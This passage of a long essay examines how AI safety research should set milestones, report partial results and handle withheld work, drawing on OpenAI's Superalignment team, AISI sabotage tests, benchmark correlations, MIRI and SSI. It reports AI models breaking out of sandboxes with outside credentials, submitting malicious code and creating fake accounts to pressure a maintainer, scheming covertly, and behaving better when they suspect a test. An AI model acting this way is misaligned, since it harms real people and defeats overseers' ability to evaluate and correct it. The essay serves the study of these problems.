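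OpenAI's announcement set a deadline of July 2027. In a footnote, OpenAI wrote that solving the problem would include convincing the machine learning and safety communities that it had done so, which made those communities a kind of grader. But the announcement set no dated steps before the deadline. When the team published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised the training of a stronger one, outsiders could not tell whether this put the team ahead of schedule or behind.

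Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team ten months into its four-year project. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and never delivered the promised fifth of its computing power.

The pledge was also smaller than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, and the company was growing quickly. If its capacity doubled every year, the pledged amount would be 2.5% of the total by the start of the fourth year. Anyone who promises resources as part of a research goal should state the amount, say when the researchers will receive it and report each year how much they used. Williams and Freund similarly suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for the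 goals on its roadmap.

OpenAI's later goals concern automated research in general. In October 2025, CEO Sam Altman called it "plausible" that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). It described the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (Ammon News, 2026, same title).

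Systems that can do such tasks clearly exist, so the announcement is believable. But the original milestone specified only a date. Altman's wording included no test, and "plausible" is compatible with almost any outcome. OpenAI then described the intern when it declared success, and it graded itself. Chen's headline attributed the claim to OpenAI, whereas Pogorelec's (2026), *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, presented it as fact. OpenAI still has 15 months to say what "a legitimate AI researcher" would have to do, and it should say so before it has a candidate system.

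The Superalignment team had been counting on an automated researcher to do most of its alignment work. OpenAI now reports that it is on course to build one, but the team no longer exists.

### Do milestones steer research towards what is easy to measure?

The main objection to milestones is that people work towards whatever someone is measuring and neglect the rest, as the makers of Levine's content recommender did. Anthropic's record fits this worry. It finished the goal with 24 countable comparisons early and retired the one that depended on how thoroughly it had examined its own arguments. But the sample is tiny, and alignment may simply be harder than finding jailbreaks.

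Milestones can also penalize researchers for changing their minds. A deadline for finishing the programming language Flare, for example, would have given Yudkowsky a reason to keep working on it after he no longer thought it worth designing. This is a particular risk in theoretical research, where the most valuable result may be the discovery that researchers have been asking the wrong question.

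Even a measurable goal may have little to do with the final aim. Mowshowitz makes this complaint about the safeguards Anthropic plans to have ready by the time AI can automate research. He thinks they are good, but that none addresses the main danger, which is that AI could improve so fast that people lose control of it. Anthropic has since at least acknowledged the problem by adding its goal on the pace of AI development. The company's yearly self-assessment, Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), has a section headed "The technical problems of AI safety are solved". Readers of the roadmap would want to know how much closer each goal would bring the company to solving those problems.

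One reply is that research without milestones is still steered by less visible forces, such as a founder's intuition or a donor's enthusiasm. In a company, the most obvious of these is commercial pressure. Capability teams have release dates and benchmark scores, so a safety team with no dates of its own may keep losing the argument over staff and computing power. This seems right, and the fate of the Superalignment team illustrates it. But leaders can also protect safety work without a public goal. Anthropic's leaders decided to move its 100 employees when the company had no dated alignment goal.

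A better reply, at least for exploratory work, is to set milestones for answering questions instead of for getting particular results. A group might promise to try a method on three problems by June, report whether it solved any of them, and drop the method if it solved none. The group meets this milestone whether the answer is yes or no, so it has no reason to disguise a failure. Anthropic's high-security prototype was partly like this, since the company said from the start that it might lower the project's priority after seeing the first phase. Such a milestone would also have suited Flare, or Beth's work on cannonballs.

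People can also grade work that is hard to quantify, as ARC did in its prize contest. A panel of named researchers could read a theoretical group's work once a year and say whether it had clarified the problem. They might be wrong or too friendly, but a convenient number is less likely to earn a good grade from them than from a formula.

Some goals that seem impossible to measure can be graded once someone designs a test. Anthropic promised to red-team its alignment arguments "thoroughly", but supporters and critics could disagree about whether it had done so. It could instead have promised an experiment in which one team trains ten models with hidden faults and ten without, and another team audits all twenty without knowing which are which. The auditors would pass if they identified at least eight of the faulty models and wrongly accused no more than two of the others. An auditor who tossed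 a coin for each model would pass about 0.3% of the time. Anthropic could have predicted, say, a 70% chance that the auditors would pass, and asked an outside group to train the models and keep the record of which were faulty.

Passing would still not prove that Claude is aligned. The test would cover only faults that people had thought of and knew how to plant, and a fault that arises by accident in ordinary training might be harder to find. The auditors might also get better at catching planted faults without getting better at catching real ones. Using new kinds of fault each year, from people the auditors have never worked with, would reduce this problem but not remove it. The experiment would therefore be a poor final test of alignment, but readers would learn much more from it than from the word "thoroughly".

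## How to report partial results as evidence

An auditing team that caught eight of ten planted faults would want to infer something about faults that nobody planted. Every partial result in long-horizon safety research needs a similar inference, from what somebody proved or measured to what people are worried about. Authors tend to describe their work carefully but leave this inference to readers. Some readers then conclude that the problem is nearly solved, and others ignore the result.

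### Theorems and their assumptions

A theorem is certain only for systems that satisfy its assumptions, so its author should say which assumptions a real AI system violates. Many test reports rely on a small theorem. If a model has the same chance *p* of misbehaving in every run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *n* is 1,000 and *p* is 0.3%, this is about 5%. A team that sees no misbehaviour in 1,000 runs can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.3%.

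Real testing can break each of these assumptions. If the team wrote 20 scenarios and ran 50 slight variations of each, the runs are not independent, and in the worst case they count as only 20, which raises the limit to about 14%. If users prompt the model in ways the testers did not anticipate, *p* may be higher in use than in the tests. If the model detects tests and behaves better in them, the 1,000 clean runs put no limit on its failure rate elsewhere. Even when the assumptions hold, a 0.3% failure rate would produce about 3,000 failures in a million runs, so readers also need to know how often people will run the model.

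A theorem can still be useful when one of its assumptions is violated, and helpful authors work out how much the violation weakens the result. In their debate sketch, Buhl and colleagues calculated how much an imperfect training signal would add to the losses. They had no such estimate for their assumption that small changes in probabilities leave the answer unchanged, so a reader cannot tell whether a slight violation would weaken the argument a little or invalidate it.

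### Experiments and the system people fear

An experimenter should say how the tested model differs from the feared one, and in which direction each difference probably pushes the result. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which a model works as a research assistant inside a leading AI company, and reports no confirmed sabotage by any of four models. The feared model would be more capable than these four, so it would have more ways to do harm and be better at hiding it. Two of the four could also tell tests from real use. Both differences make the result look more reassuring than it is.

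AISI later ran sabotage tests on Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, and neither model spontaneously attempted sabotage. AISI called this its most encouraging finding, but "not sufficient to conclude" that models would never undermine safety work in real conditions. It explained that the models might have behaved differently because they knew about the test, and that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios. It also reported that Mythos Preview continued sabotage that was already under way at roughly twice the rate of the earlier Opus 4.6. Because AISI reported the caveats and the worse result alongside the encouraging one, few readers could mistake it for proof of safety.

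Any count of bad behaviour also depends on how accurately that behaviour is detected. In a study of cheating, AISI used an automated monitor, revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how many cases it missed by checking it against examples that people had identified by hand. It then told readers to treat its figures as lower bounds. An author who has measured the share of cases missed can also estimate the true rate. For example, if a monitor catches about 80% of cases and flags 4% of runs, with few false alarms, the true rate is about 5%.

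When an experiment tests a training method, the model may learn something other than the intended lesson. Deliberative alignment, for example, trains a model to reason about written rules before it acts. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights September 25*, a digest of research papers, reports that the method substantially reduced scheming (secretly pursuing aims that developers did not intend), but that covert actions persisted and the improvement came partly from the models' awareness of being tested. Reporting only the size of the reduction would have overstated the method's effect.

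### Benchmarks and "safetywashing"

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that lets researchers compare models by score. The score on a safety benchmark may rise only because models have become more capable overall, and a company can then present a bigger model as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) takes its title from this practice and measures which benchmarks allow it.

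They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They put these scores into a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A standard technique, principal component analysis, then found the weighting of the tests, PC₁, along which the models differed most. Each model's capability score is its weighted total:

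capability score of model *i* = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

This number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, for example, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed (Spearman's correlation). They repeated the calculation with the amount of computation used to train each model, for the 21 models where they could estimate it. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

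| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Answering very hard science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
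| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Avoiding social bias | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's view | −66.8% | −66.8% |

A higher score always means safer, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse. In this sample, benchmarks of moral or factual knowledge mostly ranked models by ability, while benchmarks of behaviour did not. But Ren and colleagues warned against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation, partly because the choice of formula could matter as much as the subject. Among measures of how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, the Brier score (the squared-error score that can also grade milestone forecasts) had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root mean squared calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%.

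They also found that Google DeepMind had cited the wrong part of the BBQ benchmark as a safety measure. That part asks questions whose answers are stated in the text, and BBQ's makers included it for comparison with the ambiguous questions. Scores on it had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

These figures describe models that are long out of date, and they were never exact. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to nearly 70%. The uncertainty is even larger because several of the models came from the same families.

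One can also object to what some of the figures measure. GPQA's makers intended it for experiments on whether people can get the truth from an AI that knows more than they do. The key result of such an experiment is how much more often people reach the right answer with an oversight method than without it. Ren and colleagues instead measured how well models answer the questions. A high correlation with capabilities also doesn't mean that a safety improvement is imaginary. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, which makes users safer even if safety researchers can't take the credit. They also say that a low correlation proves little by itself. For example, a benchmark that scored models at random would have a low correlation with capabilities.

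Their recommendation that new benchmarks come with a capability correlation is still good. But authors who claim that a technique makes models safer need a more direct test, which is to compare two copies of the same model, one with the technique applied and one without.

Later work has tried to design tests that measure safety separately from ability. In 2025 Ren and other researchers released MASK, a benchmark that first establishes what a model believes, then pressures it to contradict that belief and counts how often it lies. More capable models were more accurate but not more honest. The sabotage tests at AISI also measure behaviour rather than knowledge. This is an improvement, but recognising a test is itself an ability, and it has grown as models have become more capable. A newer model may therefore do better on a test of behaviour because it is better at recognising that it is being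 tested.

### Weighing a result

Bayes' rule gives an exact way to weigh two explanations of the same result:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are how strongly a reader favoured one explanation over the other before seeing the result. Odds of 3 to 1 mean 75% against 25%. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. A ratio of 1 leaves the reader's opinion unchanged, however much work went into the experiment.

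A result Anthropic published in November 2026 needs this treatment. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from other systems. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Better training may have made the new model less inclined to break out, or it may be just as inclined but recognise tests and behave well in them. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) describes an earlier disagreement between Anthropic and AISI about which of these explained newer models' better behaviour in a different set of tests.

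To use invented probabilities, suppose a rate as low as 3.1% had a 90% chance if training improved the model and a 5% chance if nothing had changed. The likelihood ratio is 18, so a reader who started at even odds should now be about 95% sure that training worked. But suppose the same low rate also had an 80% chance if the model merely recognises tests. The result is then still strong evidence that something changed, but it barely distinguishes improvement from test recognition, because the likelihood ratio between those two explanations is only about 1.1, which moves a reader from 50% to 53%.

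More tests of the same kind would add little. Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the results are independent under each explanation, and a single ability to recognise tests could account for all of them. If ten test suites each had a ratio of 3, multiplying would give 59,049, but the correct combined ratio might be hardly more than 3.

Bad behaviour is usually better evidence than good behaviour, because a model has less reason to fake it. In July 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). These actions would be weaker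 evidence if the model thought the people were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in replays that its arguments for this were invalid, and that it often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

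To estimate a likelihood ratio, an author has to decide which results would count as bad, ideally before running the test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic didn't do this in its assessment of biological risk. Graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their submissions without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its next danger threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but he wanted to know what estimate would have led Anthropic to the opposite conclusion. Without that number, a reader can't tell whether the test could have come out badly.

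### Rates and evaluation awareness

*Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 expressed evaluation awareness, the recognition or suspicion that it was being tested, in 10 to 15% of behavioural audits, up from 1 to 3% for earlier models. By December 2026, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of runs in one test, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

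An overall rate of misbehaviour is hard to interpret when suspicion is that common. Imagine one test that produced both figures, with 1,000 scenarios. The model breaks out of the sandbox in 31 of them (3.1%) and has no suspicion in 40 (4%). If *a* is the break-out rate in the unsuspicious runs and *b* the rate in the others, then

0.04*a* + 0.96*b* = 0.031

Many pairs of values satisfy this equation. The largest possible *a* is 0.031 / 0.04, or about 78%, when *b* is zero.

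| Where the 31 break-outs occur | Rate without suspicion (40 runs) | Rate with suspicion (960 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| All in runs without suspicion | 78% | 0% |
| Spread evenly | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| All in runs with suspicion | 0% | 3.2% |

The first row would describe a model that breaks out most of the time when it thinks nobody is testing it. The second would describe a model that breaks out at the same rate whether or not it suspects a test. The real figures of 3.1% and 96% come from different tests by different organisations, so the arithmetic only illustrates why authors must break rates down and is not a finding about Mythos 5.2.

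The ceiling also depends on what counts as suspicion, since a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behavior. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for audits in which Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic found this in 43% of transcripts, but thinks the company's wording leaves the true prevalence unclear. If 43% of runs in the imaginary test were affected, the highest possible rate in the other 57% would be 5.4% instead of 78%. If an author writes only that the model "showed evaluation awareness", readers can't tell which ceiling applies.

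A breakdown also needs enough runs in the smaller group. If the 40 unsuspicious runs contained no break-outs, the 95% upper limit on the break-out rate would still be about 7%, by the formula for clean runs. The two groups may also differ in ways other than suspicion. A clumsily written scenario is more likely to arouse suspicion and may be harder to break out of, so suspicion may not be the cause of a difference between the groups.

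A better method is to run the same scenarios twice and change only the model's suspicion that it is being tested. Researchers can try this by "steering" the model, which means altering its internal activity to weaken that suspicion. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals for this kind of work, which evaluators had already done with Mythos Preview. Steering may disturb other parts of the model's thinking, so authors should also report whether the steered model still does ordinary tasks normally. AISI has tried to make the tests themselves more convincing, with a tool that imitates the settings in which companies deploy their models.

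Either method can measure how much the model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test, which is what matters. Anthropic's Constitution asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If Mythos 5.2 does so, its suspicion is harmless, even at a rate of 96%. Cheema complains that Anthropic published little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. This criticism seems fair, because readers can't work out from the rate of suspicion how far to discount the 3.1%.

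Monitoring ordinary use can help, because the model has less reason to suspect it is being tested. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that certain unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. It also reported that an outside partner had seen the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic was right to publish both results, because a monitor catches only what it was designed to look for.

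Sometimes researchers can honestly conclude only that a test revealed very little. Apollo had early access to Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and found no egregious misalignment. But the model talked about being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to gain much evidence "about the model's alignment or misalignment" without substantial further experiments, according to Anthropic's system card, as quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. If Apollo had reported only that it found no egregious misalignment, many readers would have taken the result as a pass.

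### How much does recent progress show?

Researchers looking at the same results disagree about how close alignment is to a solution. Transformer interviewed several of them in early 2026 for *No, alignment isn't solved*. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress.

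The hopeful researchers have good reasons. In the 2010s many people expected powerful AI to learn by trial and error in simulated worlds, and nobody knew how such a system would pick up human values. Today's models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and they understand those values fairly well before anyone trains them to be helpful. Companies have also released many models in small steps, so they have been able to make mistakes and correct them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who is less hopeful overall, says that basic methods for using AI to supervise AI have worked better than he expected.

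Others reply that the hard part is still untested. Jan Leike, who now leads a team at Anthropic, said researchers were doing alignment "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet. His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed that the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than people. Greenblatt expects many methods to break down once models are "qualitatively very superhuman". Models have improved a great deal since these interviews, so researchers may soon have to align superhuman ones.

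Likelihood ratios help show where people disagree. For evidence alone to move Dalrymple as far as he moved, that evidence would have to be roughly 8 to 19 times more likely in a world where AI does not cause extinction than in one where it does. The discovery that models absorb human values from text might be that strong as evidence against the old worry that nobody could convey those values at all. It is much weaker evidence against the worry that methods will fail when models become more capable than their supervisors, because people with that worry also expect today's models to behave fairly well.

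Trends are more informative than any single generation of models. If supervision kept working as the gap between supervisor and model widened, the worried researchers should change their minds. But in December Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. This is only moderate evidence for the worried view, since a model can become harder to monitor without behaving worse. So far, the hopeful researchers seem right that some old problems turned out easier than expected, but this seems to settle little about systems far more capable than people, as the worried researchers argue. An author who cites recent progress should say which of these two claims it is meant to support.

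### What a write-up must contain

- The exact result, followed by the larger claim it is meant to support, in separate sentences.
- For a theorem, every assumption, with a note on which ones real systems break and how much the conclusion then changes.
- For an experiment, how the tested model and its setting differ from the feared case, and whether each difference makes the result look better or worse.
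- For a benchmark, its correlation with general ability, and the scores of the same model with and without the technique.
- The number of runs, the number of truly different scenarios among them, and the error rate of whatever did the counting.
- Rates for runs with and without signs of evaluation awareness, with a definition of those signs. If possible, results from the same scenarios with the suspicion weakened.
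- At least one rival explanation, and how likely the result would have been if it were true.
- The result that would have changed the author's conclusion, with the date on which the author wrote it down.
- Any versions of the method that failed, or a statement of where readers can find them.

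## What to withhold, and what to publish in its place

Some researchers have good reasons not to publish everything on that list. A result might help somebody build more powerful AI before anyone knows how to make it safe, or it might help attackers, as a published collection of jailbreaks would. It might also reveal trade secrets, such as how a company trains its models. Withholding dangerous results protects the public, but trade secrecy mainly protects the company, so readers can reasonably ask for more in return when a company keeps its training methods secret.

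Outsiders cannot tell withheld progress from no progress, whatever the reason for silence. In the Singularity Institute's early years, a commenter on Less Wrong described this as a dilemma. The Institute needed people to take it seriously to attract money and researchers, but the evidence that might persuade them could be too dangerous to release. The commenter added that secrecy makes outsiders suspect a lack of rigour, and that any group serious about building Friendly AI might have to accept a bad reputation.

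Suppose that groups with real progress publish something half the time, and that groups without any have nothing to publish. By Bayes' rule, a reader who starts at even odds and hears nothing should put the chance of progress at one in three. But if a group has announced that it will stay silent either way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader learns nothing from its silence. Announcing a policy of secrecy therefore protects a group from the suspicion its silence would otherwise arouse, and hides failure.

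### MIRI's undisclosed research

In November 2018, MIRI announced a policy that *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) called "nondisclosed-by-default". Most new results would stay inside MIRI unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

The policy covered most of a research programme that MIRI had begun the year before. AI companies train their models by gradient descent, which produces systems that even their makers struggle to understand. MIRI wanted a new foundation for AI that would be transparent from the start and that people could reliably aim at a chosen goal. Outsiders learned that the researchers were building software to test their intuitions, much of it in the programming language Haskell, but not what the software did.

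One of Soares's reasons for the policy was that nobody could predict whether the work would also make AI more powerful. His example of safe work was interval arithmetic, which calculates an upper and a lower limit for each answer so that users know how large the error could be. It doesn't make computers faster, and its discoverer could safely share it with everyone. He contrasted it with probability theory, which can't by itself recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to the discovery of machine learning methods that can. MIRI could not tell which of the two its own ideas would resemble, so Soares favoured waiting, perhaps for a very long time.

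Another reason was the effect of openness on the researchers. Several of them, including Soares, had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that the discussions would stay private. Under the new policy, they could tell a colleague about an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to publish.

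Soares also thought that outsiders would gain little from early drafts. MIRI's aim was "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He compared its work at that stage to Michael Faraday's notebooks, hundreds of pages of observations about electricity and magnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists could skip the notebooks and wait for the equations. MIRI also believed it was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas would have taken time away from research.

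These are reasonable arguments against publishing, but much weaker arguments against showing the work to a few trusted outsiders. Three reviewers visiting once a year would not have spread a dangerous idea very far or taken up much of anyone's time. Soares guessed that most people outside MIRI would see no practical use in the work, and he acknowledged that some of the staff's fears about earlier ideas had looked "paranoid or silly" on reflection. This is consistent with his caution, since an idea can be useless now and dangerous in ten years, but the danger of letting someone check the work in 2018 was probably small.

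He acknowledged that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit, to help other researchers and to get scientific feedback from them. Donors would also find it harder to know "whether our work is worth supporting". He expected these drawbacks to be substantial and thought MIRI would feel the full effect of most of them. MIRI could accept them because money had become less scarce. The policy also cut off much of the outside contact that Karnofsky had wanted in 2012.

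Readers soon had an example of a claim they could not check. Soares mentioned in a footnoted aside that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which Yudkowsky had represented with a cannonball. He said a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually." The solution was probably the best news in the announcement, since Beth had wanted exactly this kind of result.

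Secrecy did not drive donors away, at least not at first. MIRI opened its yearly fundraiser four days after the announcement. According to MIRI (2018), 345 donors gave $946,981, well above the first target of $500,000 but short of the second, $1.2 million.

### What a donor could have known in 2019

The policy was a year old by the next fundraiser, in December, when MIRI (2019) asked for $1 million. MIRI gave donors a decent answer on whether it could hire people and account for its money. Two years earlier it had planned to hire about ten researchers. It had since added eight, and a ninth was due in February, which would bring the research team to 20. It had spent around $6 million that year, more than the $4.4–5.5 million it had forecast, and expected to spend about $6.8 million in 2020.

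The donor could also read some of MIRI's research. MIRI's staff had helped write *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper on how a trained AI might acquire goals its makers did not choose, and a philosophy journal had accepted another of their papers. But MIRI warned that its public examples did not necessarily represent the rest of its work, so the donor could not rely on these papers to judge the undisclosed research.

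Donors had only Soares's impressions of the undisclosed research. He reported that progress had been "slower than expected" and that he was disappointed to have spent so much time clearing up his own confusions. But he also had "a sense of steady progress". He felt less confused each week and expected exciting results reasonably soon. As an example of what encouraged him, he described noticing that order theory, a branch of mathematics, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated.

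This is weak evidence, though there is no reason to doubt that it was sincere. Researchers on the wrong track can also feel less confused every week as they become familiar with their own framework. The admission of slowness was stronger evidence, since a group asking for money has no motive to invent it. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), published before the policy, included a researcher's forecast of how much progress MIRI would make that year in each of five areas. The 2019 appeal contained no similar forecast for the undisclosed work, so the donor could not tell how far behind it was.

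A year later, MIRI gave up on the project. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He did not know whether the staff had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the work. MIRI had spent more than $13 million in two years, although not all on this project. It held no formal fundraiser that winter and said it would make its case to donors when its plans were more solid.

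Even a better-informed donor might not have foreseen this, because Soares had all the information and still believed in December 2019 that the project was on a productive track. That is a reason to want independent reviewers as well as honest insiders. A competent outsider might have noticed two of his three possible explanations, poor execution and a flawed theory. Nobody can show that secrecy caused the failure, since plenty of open research fails too, but secrecy did limit what others could learn from the failure. A researcher who read the 2020 update would know that MIRI had tried to replace gradient descent and lost hope, but not which ideas it had tried or where they failed.

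MIRI's next strategy depended on openness. In a 2024 update, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that MIRI had made policy and public communication its main priorities in 2023 because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. He added that the whole field, "including at MIRI", had made little progress compared with what was needed. A group that wants governments to halt AI development must persuade people who have no reason to trust it, and it can publish its whole argument without helping anyone build anything. The draft treaty of 2025 came from this strategy, and critics can dispute every number in it.

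### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publishes far less than MIRI ever did. Ilya Sutskever, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, announced the company in June 2024 with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross. They said safe superintelligence was their mission, name and entire product plan (Hetzner, 2024). By July 2026, SSI had raised more than $7 billion and was valued at $32 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). But the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) reported that, as of 14 November, SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration in its 29 months of existence.

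The company's latest public statements date from late July, when the chipmaker Nvidia invested in it. SSI said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year, and added, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling". Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, singled out that sentence as the one that matters. The joint announcement (NVIDIA, 2026) describes two years of quiet work on a new direction towards "powerful and robustly aligned" AI, and says Nvidia decided to become a partner after getting rare access to SSI's closely guarded research.

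Nvidia's decision is some evidence that SSI has found something, because Nvidia has skilled engineers and looked at what SSI had before it paid. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because a method that only made AI more powerful would have attracted Nvidia just as well, and Nvidia makes the computers that SSI will use. Nvidia didn't tell the public what it had seen. In the announcement, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised Sutskever's past breakthroughs and looked forward to new ones.

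While SSI published nothing, rumours spread about its work. In the summer, Gavin Baker, an investor in SSI, said that the company would launch a model in August. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that some experts believed SSI had already launched it in secret, while Sutskever said nothing. No model had appeared by 25 November. In a later forecast, FutureSearch (2026) gave SSI a 3% chance of releasing or announcing anything in the rest of the year and a 40% chance of still having published nothing by the end of 2028.

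A private company may keep its methods from competitors, but the public has an interest in whether a company that intends to build superintelligence has a way to make it safe. SSI could keep its method secret and still say what sort of result persuaded it that its approach was "worth scaling", and whether that result concerned safety or only capability. It could also say what it will let outsiders examine before it trains a system that might be dangerous.

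### Four substitutes for publication

The easiest substitute is to tell readers that something is missing and why. MIRI did this for a whole research programme, which was enough to stop readers from mistaking its public papers for all of its work. A more useful notice would describe each withheld item by type, such as "a proof" or "a failed experiment", and give the reason for withholding it. But readers have to take the author's word for all of this, and a group with no results can claim to be withholding some. A very specific notice can also reveal what it is meant to withhold. If a company says that it left out of its paper a method of jailbreaking its model by translating the question, it has published most of the method.

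Confidential reviewers can read research that is withheld from the public and publish their opinion of it. This is the best remedy for the problem donors faced in 2019, because a reviewer could have told them whether MIRI's ideas were clear and new, and whether the work was making progress. But readers must trust the reviewers' competence and independence. Very few people may be qualified, and they may be the author's friends or rivals. The author also usually chooses the reviewers, and may stop inviting the harsh ones. Nvidia's look at SSI's research resembled a confidential review, but Nvidia had money at stake and published no assessment.

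An author can also publish later. Security researchers commonly tell a software company about a flaw and wait, often for 90 days, before telling everyone else. This works because the details are fairly harmless once the company has repaired the flaw. Trade secrets also lose their value as competitors catch up. An idea that could make AI more powerful may not become safe on any particular date, which is why Soares would not set one. He also recognised that delay gives others less time to build on a result and may lead them to waste effort rediscovering it. An author who can't promise to publish by a certain date can at least promise to reconsider by then and announce the decision.

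Delaying publication doesn't help a funder who has to decide now, and it lets authors make false claims about when they knew something. A group could publish in 2030 and say that it had known the answer since 2026. Cryptographic commitments prevent this by proving that a text already existed on a given date. Galileo used an anagram for a similar purpose in 1610. He sent other astronomers a jumble of letters, which he later rearranged into a Latin sentence about Saturn to show that he had made the discovery first. But an anagram doesn't tie its author to a single text, and Kepler rearranged the same letters into a sentence about two moons of Mars.

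A hash function does this much better. It is a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. The author joins the document *m* to a long random string *r* and publishes only the result:

*c* = *H*(*r* ‖ *m*)

Here *H* is the hash function and ‖ means that one text follows the other. When the author later releases *r* and *m*, anyone can run *H* on them and check that the result is *c*. Changing a single letter of *m* would give a completely different result, and nobody has publicly shown a practical way to find two texts that give the same result under a standard function such as SHA-256. Without the random string *r*, someone who suspected that *m* was a sentence like "The auditors caught 8 of the 10 faults" could try every number from 0 to 10 and see which one produced *c*.

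The date is only as reliable as the place where the author published *c*, so the author should choose a place they can't alter, such as a newspaper or a public archive run by others. A commitment also doesn't show that the text is true or important. A group could commit to two documents, one predicting that its method will work and one predicting that it will fail, and open only the one that turns out to be right. To prevent this, the group should number its commitments publicly, promise to open all of them by a stated date, and let readers count any unopened one as a miss.

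Commitments suit forecasts particularly well. In December 2019, MIRI could have sealed a list of the results that Soares expected soon. If the list was still too dangerous to open a year later, a confidential reviewer could have checked it against *c* and told donors how many had arrived. Donors would have learned nothing more from this in 2019, but by 2020 they would have had a record of how well MIRI had predicted its own progress.

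### Anthropic's rules on redaction and review

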